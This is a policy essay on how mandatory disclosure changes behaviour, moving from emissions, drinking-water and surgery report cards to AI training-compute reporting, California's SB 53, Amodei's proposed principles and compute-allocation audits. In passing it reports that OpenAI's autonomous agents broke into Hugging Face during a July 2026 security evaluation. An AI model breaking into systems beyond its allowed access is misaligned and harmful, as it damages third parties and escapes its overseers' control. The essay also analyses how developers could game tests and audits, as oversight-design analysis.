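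Greenhouse gas reporting differs from the mining case because most of the facts were new. Large American industrial plants had to measure their emissions from 2010, but only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) saw the figures until it published them in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these plants with Canadian ones, which had been in a public reporting programme since 2004. After publication, the American plants' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian plants'.

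Measuring emissions and reporting them privately had no significant effect. This result is less certain than the main one because Tomar had to estimate the plants' emissions before 2010, but it counts against the idea that managers will cut waste as soon as they have to measure it.

Companies seem to have cut emissions because they could see their rivals' figures. Plants that turned out to emit more carbon for their output than similar plants made larger cuts, but this pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked plants using figures that were public at the time. Differences in emissions within an industry shrank by 20 to 31%. The cuts were also larger at companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings, and in states whose senators favoured climate legislation. Tomar concludes that managers used their rivals' figures to judge their own performance, partly because they feared new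 laws. He found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public.

The plants certify their own reports, and the EPA had never punished anyone for a false one, so some of the 7.9% reduction might reflect changes in reporting rather than in emissions. But companies with American plants increased their investment by 2.5% of assets relative to those with Canadian plants, which they wouldn't have needed to do just to change a calculation. The cuts were also concentrated in industries such as cement, where moving production abroad is difficult, so companies didn't simply relocate it. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, although this result lost statistical significance when Tomar included all his control variables.

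American water utilities also responded to disclosure, although their customers could do very little. Since 1998, they have had to produce a yearly report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people must mail it to customers, those serving 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and smaller ones need only provide it on request. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44%. For severe health violations, the Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure laws, puts the reduction at 40 to 57%.

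Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the analysis to more than 46,000 utilities nationwide. Health violations fell by about a third, and the reduction lasted for at least the four years they could observe. It was much less clear whether mailing the report or posting it online had any additional effect, so how easily customers could see it seems not to have mattered much.

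Baker and colleagues think the utilities most likely learned from preparing the reports and improved their procedures. Pressure from customers probably wasn't the cause. Nearly all the utilities are local monopolies, and the researchers calculate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, so a utility would lose few sales even if everyone switched to bottled water. The response also didn't vary with customers' income, race or politics, as it might have if voters were applying pressure.

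That explanation is incomplete, because utilities already had to test their water before 1998. The new task was to gather a year's results into one document, which may have helped managers notice a pattern in failures they had treated as isolated. Every utility that compiled a report also had to release it, so the studies can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of fearing embarrassment. Tomar's result suggests that the fear played some part.

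Utilities can also reduce recorded violations without making the water safer. A utility that adds more disinfectant kills more microbes but creates more by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues looked for this trade-off and didn't find it. They could not rule out strategic sampling, in which a utility takes its samples in a way that avoids finding a violation, so some of the recorded improvement may not be real. Earlier research had found this behaviour, but checking for it nationally would have required paper records from every utility.

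### When only the record improves

Heart surgeons can improve their published results by turning patients away. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing similar figures that November. Both states adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the database doesn't record.

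Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database, and each has a predicted 5% risk of dying after surgery. The surgeon can tell that half have a 2% risk and the other half an 8% risk. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about five die, as predicted. If the surgeon accepts only the healthier half, about one of those 50 dies, and the published death rate is much lower than predicted. The surgeon is no more skilled than before, and 50 people have gone without an operation that might have helped them.

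Studies that looked only at patients who had surgery credited New York's reports with dramatic improvements. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, followed elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Surgeons' choice of patients doesn't affect who is in this group, so it should show the reports' effect on everyone who might have needed the operation.

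Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became 4 to 5% less ill relative to those in the rest of the country, judging by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart-attack patients as a whole did not. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Among the sicker patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Hospital spending rose by about 4%.

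The reports did some good, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have improved their methods over a longer period than the study covered.

Restaurant hygiene grades once seemed a much more encouraging example. Los Angeles County introduced letter grades in 1998, and a 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades, often citing the fall in illness.

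Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. The longer series showed a very large salmonella outbreak in Southern California before the grades began. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling by 1998. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading policies, and the effect disappeared when they used a better comparison.

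Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, stood by their result. They found that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but conceded that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This is possible, for example through restaurant chains, but it can't explain a decline that began about four years before the grades.

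The grades may still prevent some illness. In an earlier version of their re-examination, Ho and colleagues point out that a few outbreaks account for most admissions, so the improved tests could miss even a substantial effect. They also did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. But higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens if inspectors become more generous once a grade affects a restaurant's business. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws in how grading worked in practice. According to the Transparency Policy Project, these included grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

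The mining study is more convincing than the restaurant study because the researchers could check the published violations against separate data on injuries. A disclosure rule is easier to trust if someone also measures the outcome it is meant to improve, preferably for everyone affected and not only those in the published record.

### Monitoring that people can predict

The timing of measurements can also make a record misleading. The EPA requires every American county to keep fine particles in the air below certain limits, but many monitoring sites sample only once every six days. This costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates a year in advance.

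In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that sampled the air one day in six. The air contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared when a site closed. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so there is no obvious explanation other than a response to the monitoring schedule.

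A 7% drop in pollution on monitored days can be enough to bring a county into legal compliance. One of the limits was an average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. If a county's air contains 16 micrograms on unmonitored days and 7% less on monitored days, the monitor records an average of 14.9 and the county complies, although its true average is about 15.8.

Local governments may have helped create the gap. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal money for roads, so officials have a strong reason to want clean readings. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. This suggests officials timed some warnings to keep the recorded pollution low.

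Although a regulator imposes these penalties, readings published to bring public pressure would have the same weakness. Choosing the monitoring days at random and keeping them secret would fix this. A factory that cuts pollution on one day then has only a one-in-six chance of improving its record, so it has no reason to favour any particular day. Whether it cuts pollution every day or not at all, the readings will fairly represent its pollution.

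Random dates don't help if local officials can switch the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou compared outages at air-quality monitors with local forecasts of bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. The researchers tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found groups of monitors with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

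### Publishing training compute

If a government required developers to publish the training compute of each model, the studies of avoidance described earlier would be much easier, because researchers would no longer depend on estimates that can be wrong by a factor of three. But publication would also give developers new reasons to change the number.

Almost everyone wants injuries and emissions to fall, but people disagree about what a good compute figure looks like. Customers might take a large figure as a sign that a model is good, investors that the company is ahead, and legislators that it needs watching. Readers might take a small figure as a sign that the developer is unusually efficient, as they did with DeepSeek's low reported cost. If readers react in opposite ways, publication may put little pressure on developers in either direction.

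Customers who can try a model have little use for a published figure for its training compute. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than the model it replaced, so anyone who judged quality by compute would have preferred the older one. The figure would have more influence on people who can't easily test a model, such as small investors or a minister deciding which company to invite to the country.

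Of those who read public disclosures, rivals are best able to act on them. In Tomar's study, plants that emitted more than similar plants caught up by cutting their emissions. Disclosing compute could have the opposite effect, because a developer that uses less than its rivals might catch up by using more. If it planned a run of 5 × 10^26 operations and learned that the leading model took 10^27, matching the leader would cost another $350 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. No company would spend that much for appearances alone, but it might if it believed customers would buy only the best model.

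Publication could also slow a race. If the developer had feared that its rival was using 2 × 10^27 operations and then learned that the true figure was 10^27, it might spend less than it had planned. The effect on total compute therefore depends partly on whether developers currently overestimate or underestimate one another's use, which outsiders can't know.

Test scores would make the comparison more useful. If a developer used 3 × 10^26 operations to reach the same scores that a rival reached with 10^26, it would learn that it might have saved about $140 million. It would then look for better methods, much as the plants with high emissions for their output did. Better methods would reduce waste but also let developers build more capable models below a fixed compute threshold.

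A single compute total shows rivals that a better method exists without revealing what it is. The American emissions data were much more detailed, often covering individual boilers and furnaces. Separate compute figures for pre-training, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would help a regulator find missing operations, but rivals would also learn more from them. Developers would probably resist reporting them. When the EPA proposed its programme, it received 766 letters about emissions from burning fuel, the vast majority from manufacturers who thought the requirements were excessive and wanted figures no more detailed than a total for each plant.

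Developers could also choose how to count compute depending on who will read the figure. In the earlier distillation example, a developer could include the teacher model's compute in the student's total to impress investors, or leave it out to avoid a legal duty. Requiring companies to give the public and the regulator the same figure would discourage both overstating and understating, though a standard counting method would do so more effectively.

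Even an honestly reported compute figure is a poor measure of how carefully a developer works. A mine has to become safer to have fewer injuries, but a developer can halve its training compute without making its model less dangerous, or double it without taking more care. To make developers more careful, governments should publish measures closer to the harm, such as accidents or independent test results, and watch for the kind of selection that surgeons practised.

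Timing matters less for a training total than for air quality because the total covers the whole run, but it does matter when someone checks the total. If an auditor announces which days' computer records it will examine, a developer that has left some work out of the count can make sure the records for those days match. If the developer has left out all the work from a fifth of the days, and the auditor chooses ten days at random after the run ends, there is about an 89% chance that the auditor will pick at least one of the omitted days. The developer must not be able to delete the records first, just as an official must not be able to switch off an air-quality monitor. A published split of compute between safety and other work would be easier to manipulate than a training total, because a developer could move chips to safety research just before a known reporting date.

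A regulator that only wants to know how much compute developers use could keep the figures confidential. Tomar's finding that private reporting didn't change emissions is disappointing for climate policy, but a similar result would be an advantage here, because the regulator wants to measure compute without giving developers a new target. However, outsiders couldn't check confidential figures. In France, independent researchers discovered that the peak at 49 employees came mostly from misreporting.

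Publishing the figures a year or two late would keep most of the benefit. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a year-old figure describes a run a quarter the size of the current largest, which makes it a poor target for rivals. Researchers could still check the figures for bunching or compare them with other records.

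## Duties triggered by testing or release, and the first year of California's law

A developer can disclose only what it knows, and it has some choice over what it finds out. It needs a training compute figure to plan a run, so a duty to publish that figure gives it no reason to stop measuring. But finding a model's dangerous abilities takes expensive tests, and a developer that would have to publish a bad result can avoid getting one by not running the test.

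### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, work out when this happens. In their model, each firm sells a product without knowing how dangerous it is, but can pay for a test to find out. The test costs some firms more than others. Customers know the average danger of such products but can't see whether a firm has tested, and they buy less when they expect more harm. A firm can prove its result if it chooses to reveal it.

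Suppose six developers have each finished a model, and each model has an even chance of containing a serious flaw that only a test would reveal. A developer earns (10 − h)² million dollars, where h is the harm that customers expect. The developer therefore earns $100 million if customers know the model is sound (h = 0) and $36 million if they know it is flawed (h = 4). Testing would cost four of the developers $10 million each, and the other two, whose models are harder to test, $30 million each.

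If the law requires developers to publish their test results, a developer that tests earns either 100 or 36, an average of 68. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to publish, so its customers expect the average harm of 2 and it earns 64. Testing therefore raises average earnings by only 4, and no developer pays for it.

If developers are allowed to withhold test results, four of them test. On average, two of those find a flaw and say nothing, and customers can't tell them apart from the two developers that never tested. Three of these four silent developers have a flawed model on average, so customers expect a harm of 3 and each of the four earns 49. A developer that tests earns 100 if it finds no flaw and 49 if it finds one, while a developer that doesn't test always earns 49.

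| Developer's earnings before the cost of testing, $ million | Must publish results | May stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Test finds no flaw | 100 | 100 |
| Test finds a flaw | 36 | 49 |
| No test | 64 | 49 |
| Average with a test | 68 | 74.5 |
| Most it would pay for the test | 4 | 25.5 |

The duty to publish makes the test less valuable to a developer in two ways. The developer can no longer hide a bad result, and it has less to fear from having no result, because customers stop suspecting that silent developers are hiding something. Without the duty, firms with bad results can stay silent because customers can't tell them apart from firms with no results. In some other economic models, by contrast, customers assume the worst of any silent firm, so every firm ends up disclosing.

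Polinsky and Shavell prove that either requiring disclosure or leaving it voluntary can be better for society. Under a duty to disclose, customers learn everything that firms know, but firms know more when they can keep quiet. In the example, if the demand curve is a straight line, customers gain half as much as developers earn. Total value is then 576 with the duty, even though it stops all testing. Without the duty, total value is only 554, because the four tests cost 40 and customers learn only the good news.

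The model leaves out repairs, which matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a developer can remove a flaw with $20 million of further training. A flawed AI system then earns the developer $80 million instead of $36 million, and the test is worth $26 million even if the developer must publish the result. In this example, the duty to publish discourages a $10 million test only if the flaw would cost more than $52 million to fix. Developers therefore have the most reason to avoid looking for problems they don't expect to be able to fix.

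The model also assumes that customers suffer the harm themselves, so a firm with good news can win their business by disclosing it. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease would have no dealings with the developer, and its customers may not pay extra for a model that is less useful to criminals. The developer would then have little reason to test under voluntary disclosure either. Leaving developers free to stay silent is therefore a poor solution for catastrophic risks, and changing the incentive to test makes more sense.

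### Restoring the reason to look

The most direct remedy is to require the test as well as the report. Polinsky and Shavell agree that this would solve the problem if governments could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American bicycle makers, for example, must test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

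A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, on which it later based its draft bill, proposed that developers test for four categories of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems (Anthropic, 2026). A developer could pass every test on such a list and still have no reason to look for a fifth risk. It could also run the required tests half-heartedly. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that companies' voluntary safety policies commonly include an intention to test in ways that don't underestimate a model's abilities. Regulators would find it hard to tell from the results alone whether a developer had done so.

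Outside evaluators can help because the developer no longer decides what to look for. An evaluator with the same access as an employee can read internal messages, notice that a team has dropped an awkward test, and run it. This works only if the developer can't easily dismiss evaluators who find too much. Employees can do some of the same work, and SB 53 protects those who report dangers. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that developers must also maintain an internal process for such reports.

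Another approach is to reduce what a developer loses when a test finds a flaw. Suppose a developer in the example had to report a flaw to a regulator but not to its customers. Customers would hear nothing, as before, so four developers would pay for the test, and the regulator would learn about the two flaws. California treats accidents roughly this way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from the state's public-records law. But customers remain uninformed, and a developer may still avoid testing if it expects the regulator to respond with expensive orders.

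SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, but it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). This exemption should protect a developer that tested carefully and drew the wrong conclusion. It may also protect one that never tested and says in good faith that it knows of no problem, depending on whether a court considers its ignorance reasonable.

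Liability for what a developer should have known gives the developer a direct reason to test. Suppose half the models are flawed, and a flawed model has a one-in-five chance of causing an accident with $100 million in damages. A court would make the developer pay if a reasonable test would have revealed the flaw, but not if the developer had tested and published the result. Skipping the test would then cost the developer an expected $10 million. This raises the value of the test from $4 million to $14 million, so the developer pays for it. Liability only for known dangers would discourage testing, because every worrying result would become evidence for a future lawsuit.

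Polinsky and Shavell consider a simpler rule, strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Customers don't need to know the risk because the firm will compensate them, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference. The firm still wants to know the risk so that it can set its price. Like the liability for disasters discussed earlier, both rules lose their effect when the damage would exceed everything the firm owns.

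### When the duty begins

The event that triggers a duty also affects what a developer does. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and releasing the latest one would bring in an extra $8 million before its successor is ready. If release triggers duties costing $10 million, the developer is better off keeping this model for its own researchers and waiting to release a later one. If the same duties begin when its staff start using the model, it must pay the $10 million whether or not it releases the model, so it releases it to earn the extra $8 million.

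If the duties cost only $2 million, the developer releases the model under either rule. California's transparency report is probably closer to this case, so the paperwork alone shouldn't keep many models in-house. Postponing a release saves even less than skipping it, because it only delays the cost. A developer has a much stronger reason to hold a model back if the report would reveal a fault that could lose it large contracts.

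Longer internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, and a duty that begins at public release comes too late to address this. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another danger is that a developer may use its strongest model internally for months to build the next one.

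SB 53 uses several triggers. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, the transparency report is due by the time a developer deploys a new model. Large developers must also regularly summarize internal risks whether or not they release a model, so keeping a model in-house doesn't exempt them from every duty. But these summaries go only to the state, so the companies can still avoid publicity.

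IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for safety teams and regulators, proposes one standard for the internal-use reports that three sets of rules now require. The reports should describe the developer's safeguards and the remaining risks. A common standard would make it harder for developers to meet the requirement with a vague summary, and it would save them from writing three different reports.

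Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that rarely checks its records will discover fewer incidents, and will discover them later. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, the attack took place on 11–13 July and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July. A reporting period that runs from discovery would have started a week after the attack ended, and might never have started if nobody had investigated.

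A duty that begins with training doesn't affect a developer's choice between internal use and release, because it applies either way. But an early risk assessment has to rely on forecasts, because there is no model to test yet. Such a duty might also lead a developer to continue training an old model instead of starting a new one, unless the law treats a large enough extension as a new model.

### Amodei's five principles

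Dario Amodei wants duties that begin earlier than most of California's. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, gives "an early outline" of legislation with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing the frontier. He considers a complete halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies should slow down enough to build AI safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese account of the essay, describes how each element would work.

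| | SB 53 | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| When developers assess risk | Before release; large developers also report on internal use | At the start of training, at the start of internal use and at release |
| Who tests | The developer, which describes any outside assessments | A government agency or a third party that it authorises |
| Access for evaluators | No requirement | Similar to an employee's |
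| Power to stop a model | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation | An agency could block training, internal use or release |
| Using a new model to improve later ones | No limit | A wait of about 60–90 days after a large advance, which an agency could extend |
| Safety standards | The developer writes its own | Stricter as the model's abilities increase |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report to the state | Public disclosure |

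These principles would remove most of a company's reason to avoid testing, because someone else would do it. They would also remove the advantage of keeping a model in-house. Amodei proposes that federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) notes that companies would stay liable for the harm they cause even if they had followed the rules. Otherwise, a company could defend itself by pointing to the required tests and would have no reason to run any others.

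A bad test result could stop a training run under Amodei's principles, whereas under SB 53 it leads only to an unfavourable disclosure in a report. Developers would therefore have more reason to influence the tests, for instance by arguing over which abilities count, and the evaluators' independence would matter more. Public disclosure of serious incidents would also bring back some of the harm to developers that California's confidentiality prevents.

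The waiting period would also create a notch. If a developer produces a major new model every 150 days, a 75-day wait would let it use each model for research for only half the time before the next one arrives. The developer could avoid the wait by advancing in smaller steps, each too small to trigger it. It could also try to use an unfinished version of the model before training officially ends. Lawmakers could counter the first tactic by measuring progress since the last model that completed a wait, and the second by starting the restriction during training.

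Some of Amodei's opponents want much stricter limits than he does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban based on a model's abilities would give developers the strongest reason of all not to measure those abilities, so it would need outside testing even more than Amodei's plan does.

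### Promises that the state can enforce

SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls this an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. But a developer can also comply by promising less in its framework.

Suppose a company considers promising to finish its safety tests before anyone on its staff uses a new model. The promise would attract employees and customers worth $1 million, but the company has a one-in-five chance of having to break it. If breaking it would do $3 million of damage to the company's reputation, the expected cost is $0.6 million and the company makes the promise. If the law adds a $1 million fine and $2 million in legal costs, the expected cost rises to $1.2 million. The company then drops the promise, or writes that it will test "where appropriate".

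Enforcement could also make promises more valuable by making them more believable. If the promise above were worth $1.5 million once the state enforced it, the company would make it after all. Amodei claims that good practices bring rewards. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His account is not impartial, but competition for staff is a plausible reason for a company not to cut its commitments to the legal minimum.

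In the best-known case of a company promising less, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version takes back a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models and has no mandatory approval mechanism for releases. He expects the change to weaken other companies' commitments too.

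The timing fits the theory, but thezvi attributes a competitive explanation to Anthropic, which is that a developer that stops to improve safety may fall behind others that don't. That would have been a reason to change the policy even without a law. The policy itself gives little sign that legal risk shaped it. In it, Anthropic writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but isn't meant to be comprehensive. A company could therefore keep a cautious document for the regulator and a more ambitious one for everyone else, which would limit the damage from enforcement but also limit what the state can enforce.

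A minimum standard would stop developers from removing the substance from their frameworks. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model parameters, but mostly lets developers decide how strict to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SB 53 requires developers to update their frameworks at least once a year. Even without a minimum standard, researchers could score each new version in the same way to see whether developers' promises were becoming weaker.

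### The first year of SB 53

California intended the law to produce evidence before the state adopted any stricter rules. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI was developing. A state working group then recommended practices that shaped the narrower law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In June 2026, Amodei gave a similar reason for Anthropic's support of the law, saying that legislators who wrote detailed rules too early might impose pointless work and miss the most important risks.

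*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November, examines how California is implementing the law, which it calls "a critical first step". It leaves some basic matters for the state to decide, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

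Their concern about incidents is well founded, because most parts of the statute's definition of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify because it injured nobody, even though it revealed more about the dangers of AI agents than many accidents that would qualify.

The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, but not the incident reports or the summaries of internal risks. According to McGuireWoods, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals of incidents each year from 2027. Even these totals will be hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean that more incidents occurred or that developers looked harder for them, and a total of zero could mean that developers were careful or that they failed to notice incidents.

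Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law. A shortage of penalties could mean that developers were keeping their promises, that the promises were too vague to break, or that nobody had checked. To tell these apart, the state would need to compare developers' records with their frameworks, as Illinois auditors will do from 2028.

The frameworks are poor evidence that the law changed anything. Twelve companies had published them after a summit in Seoul in 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. METR compared these voluntary policies in March 2025 and found commitments on when to test models, how to oversee compliance and when to halt development. A company's January 2026 framework shows an effect of the law only if it contains something the company had previously left out.

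### A baseline for transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) can help with this comparison because its researchers finished scoring companies by October 2025, before the law took effect. The index gives each company up to 100 points for what it discloses about its main model, how it built the model and how people use it. Seven of the thirteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). The researchers prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

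Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down significantly from the year before. Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, while the other eleven companies averaged about 45. Neither xAI nor Midjourney had submitted a report. For xAI, the index examined Grok 3, the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations, so one of the least transparent developers had trained a model large enough for SB 53.

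Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that these four companies earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they built their models. Business customers may be better at demanding information, or these companies may have less to lose by giving it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

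SB 53 is meant to provide such an incentive, so the next scores will help show whether it works. If it does, the companies it covers should improve more than those whose models are too small to be covered, and the companies that disclosed least should improve most. The comparison would work best on questions about safety testing and risk. The index also covers matters such as training data and environmental impact, on which SB 53 requires little, so a rise in the total score could have nothing to do with the law. If the same companies also improved on those matters, that would suggest another cause.

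### The law, earlier promises and the July incident

The Hugging Face incident makes the second half of 2026 especially hard to interpret. A developer that tightened its controls in August was most likely responding to the recent attack by another company's agents, not to SB 53, which had been in force since January. Changes between January and July are better evidence of the law's effect, although developers had known since September 2025 that it was coming and could have prepared earlier.

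The most burdensome measures of the autumn went beyond what the law requires. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and the model's behaviour. It also transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. It plans to test a 14-day wait before using its most advanced new models in research to improve later ones. During the wait, staff will be able to use the new models for safety and security research if Anthropic has found them safe for internal use.

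Amodei said the postponement "was not due to any safety or security incidents" (The National, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update*, 2026). This seems to rule out an incident as the direct cause, but the July attack could still have changed how seriously the company took the risk. The prospect of new legislation may also have played a part. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected the regulatory landscape to change when Democrats took control of Congress in January. A company that adopts a 14-day wait before Congress debates one of 60 to 90 days can show that the idea works and may influence how long the legal wait will be.

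SB 53's effect is easiest to detect in work that developers had no reason to do before. The best candidate is the regular summaries of internal risk, because they require a company to examine how its own staff use a model even if the company never releases it. The state could check whether this duty led any company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped by comparing the summaries from before July with those from after it, and with the companies' earlier internal assessments.

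## Rules on how developers divide their compute

California asks large developers to report the risks of using their models internally, but not how much compute they use to build their next model. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace", or deliberately slow, the research that AI systems increasingly carry out themselves. Several groups have since proposed rules on compute allocation, or how a developer divides its chips among uses such as serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer.

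A developer can't escape a limit on the percentage of its compute that goes to research by training a smaller model or by moving operations from one stage of training to another, because all of this work still counts as research. But it could buy more chips, so that a small percentage of them is enough for the research it wants, or it could label some of that research as something else.

### Publishing the split

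*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked it. Each company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it, the type of chip and the hours used. For a research job, the log would also point to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a customer's request, it would record whether the exchange was later used in training.

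Chips differ in speed, so the company would convert all these hours into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. It would have some choice of conversion method. Nvidia's H20, for example, would count for more if the method counted memory as well as speed. A developer that serves customers with such chips would prefer that method because it makes research look like a smaller share of the total. Dean and Larsen would require companies to publish their conversion ratios.

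People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Any work that makes models even slightly more capable would count as capabilities research, whether or not it also makes them safer. Chips that are switched off, broken or not yet in service would count as idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of what a company might publish, with and without a limit on capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
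|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities share, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Each report would also include an estimate of its error rate, a list of any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities. The company would choose these projects at random, with those that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

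Others have suggested publishing audited totals every day, so that rivals and the public could raise the alarm as soon as one developer accelerated. Large training runs last for months, so figures published every two weeks would probably reveal an acceleration soon enough. The length of the period matters more once there is a cap on capabilities research. Under a 15% cap measured over a year, a developer could put all its chips into that research for almost eight weeks and still comply. If the period were two weeks, it could do so for only about two days.

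### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

The best public figures for a real developer come from the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its planned share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides to divide its compute, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the split from the accounts.

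| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
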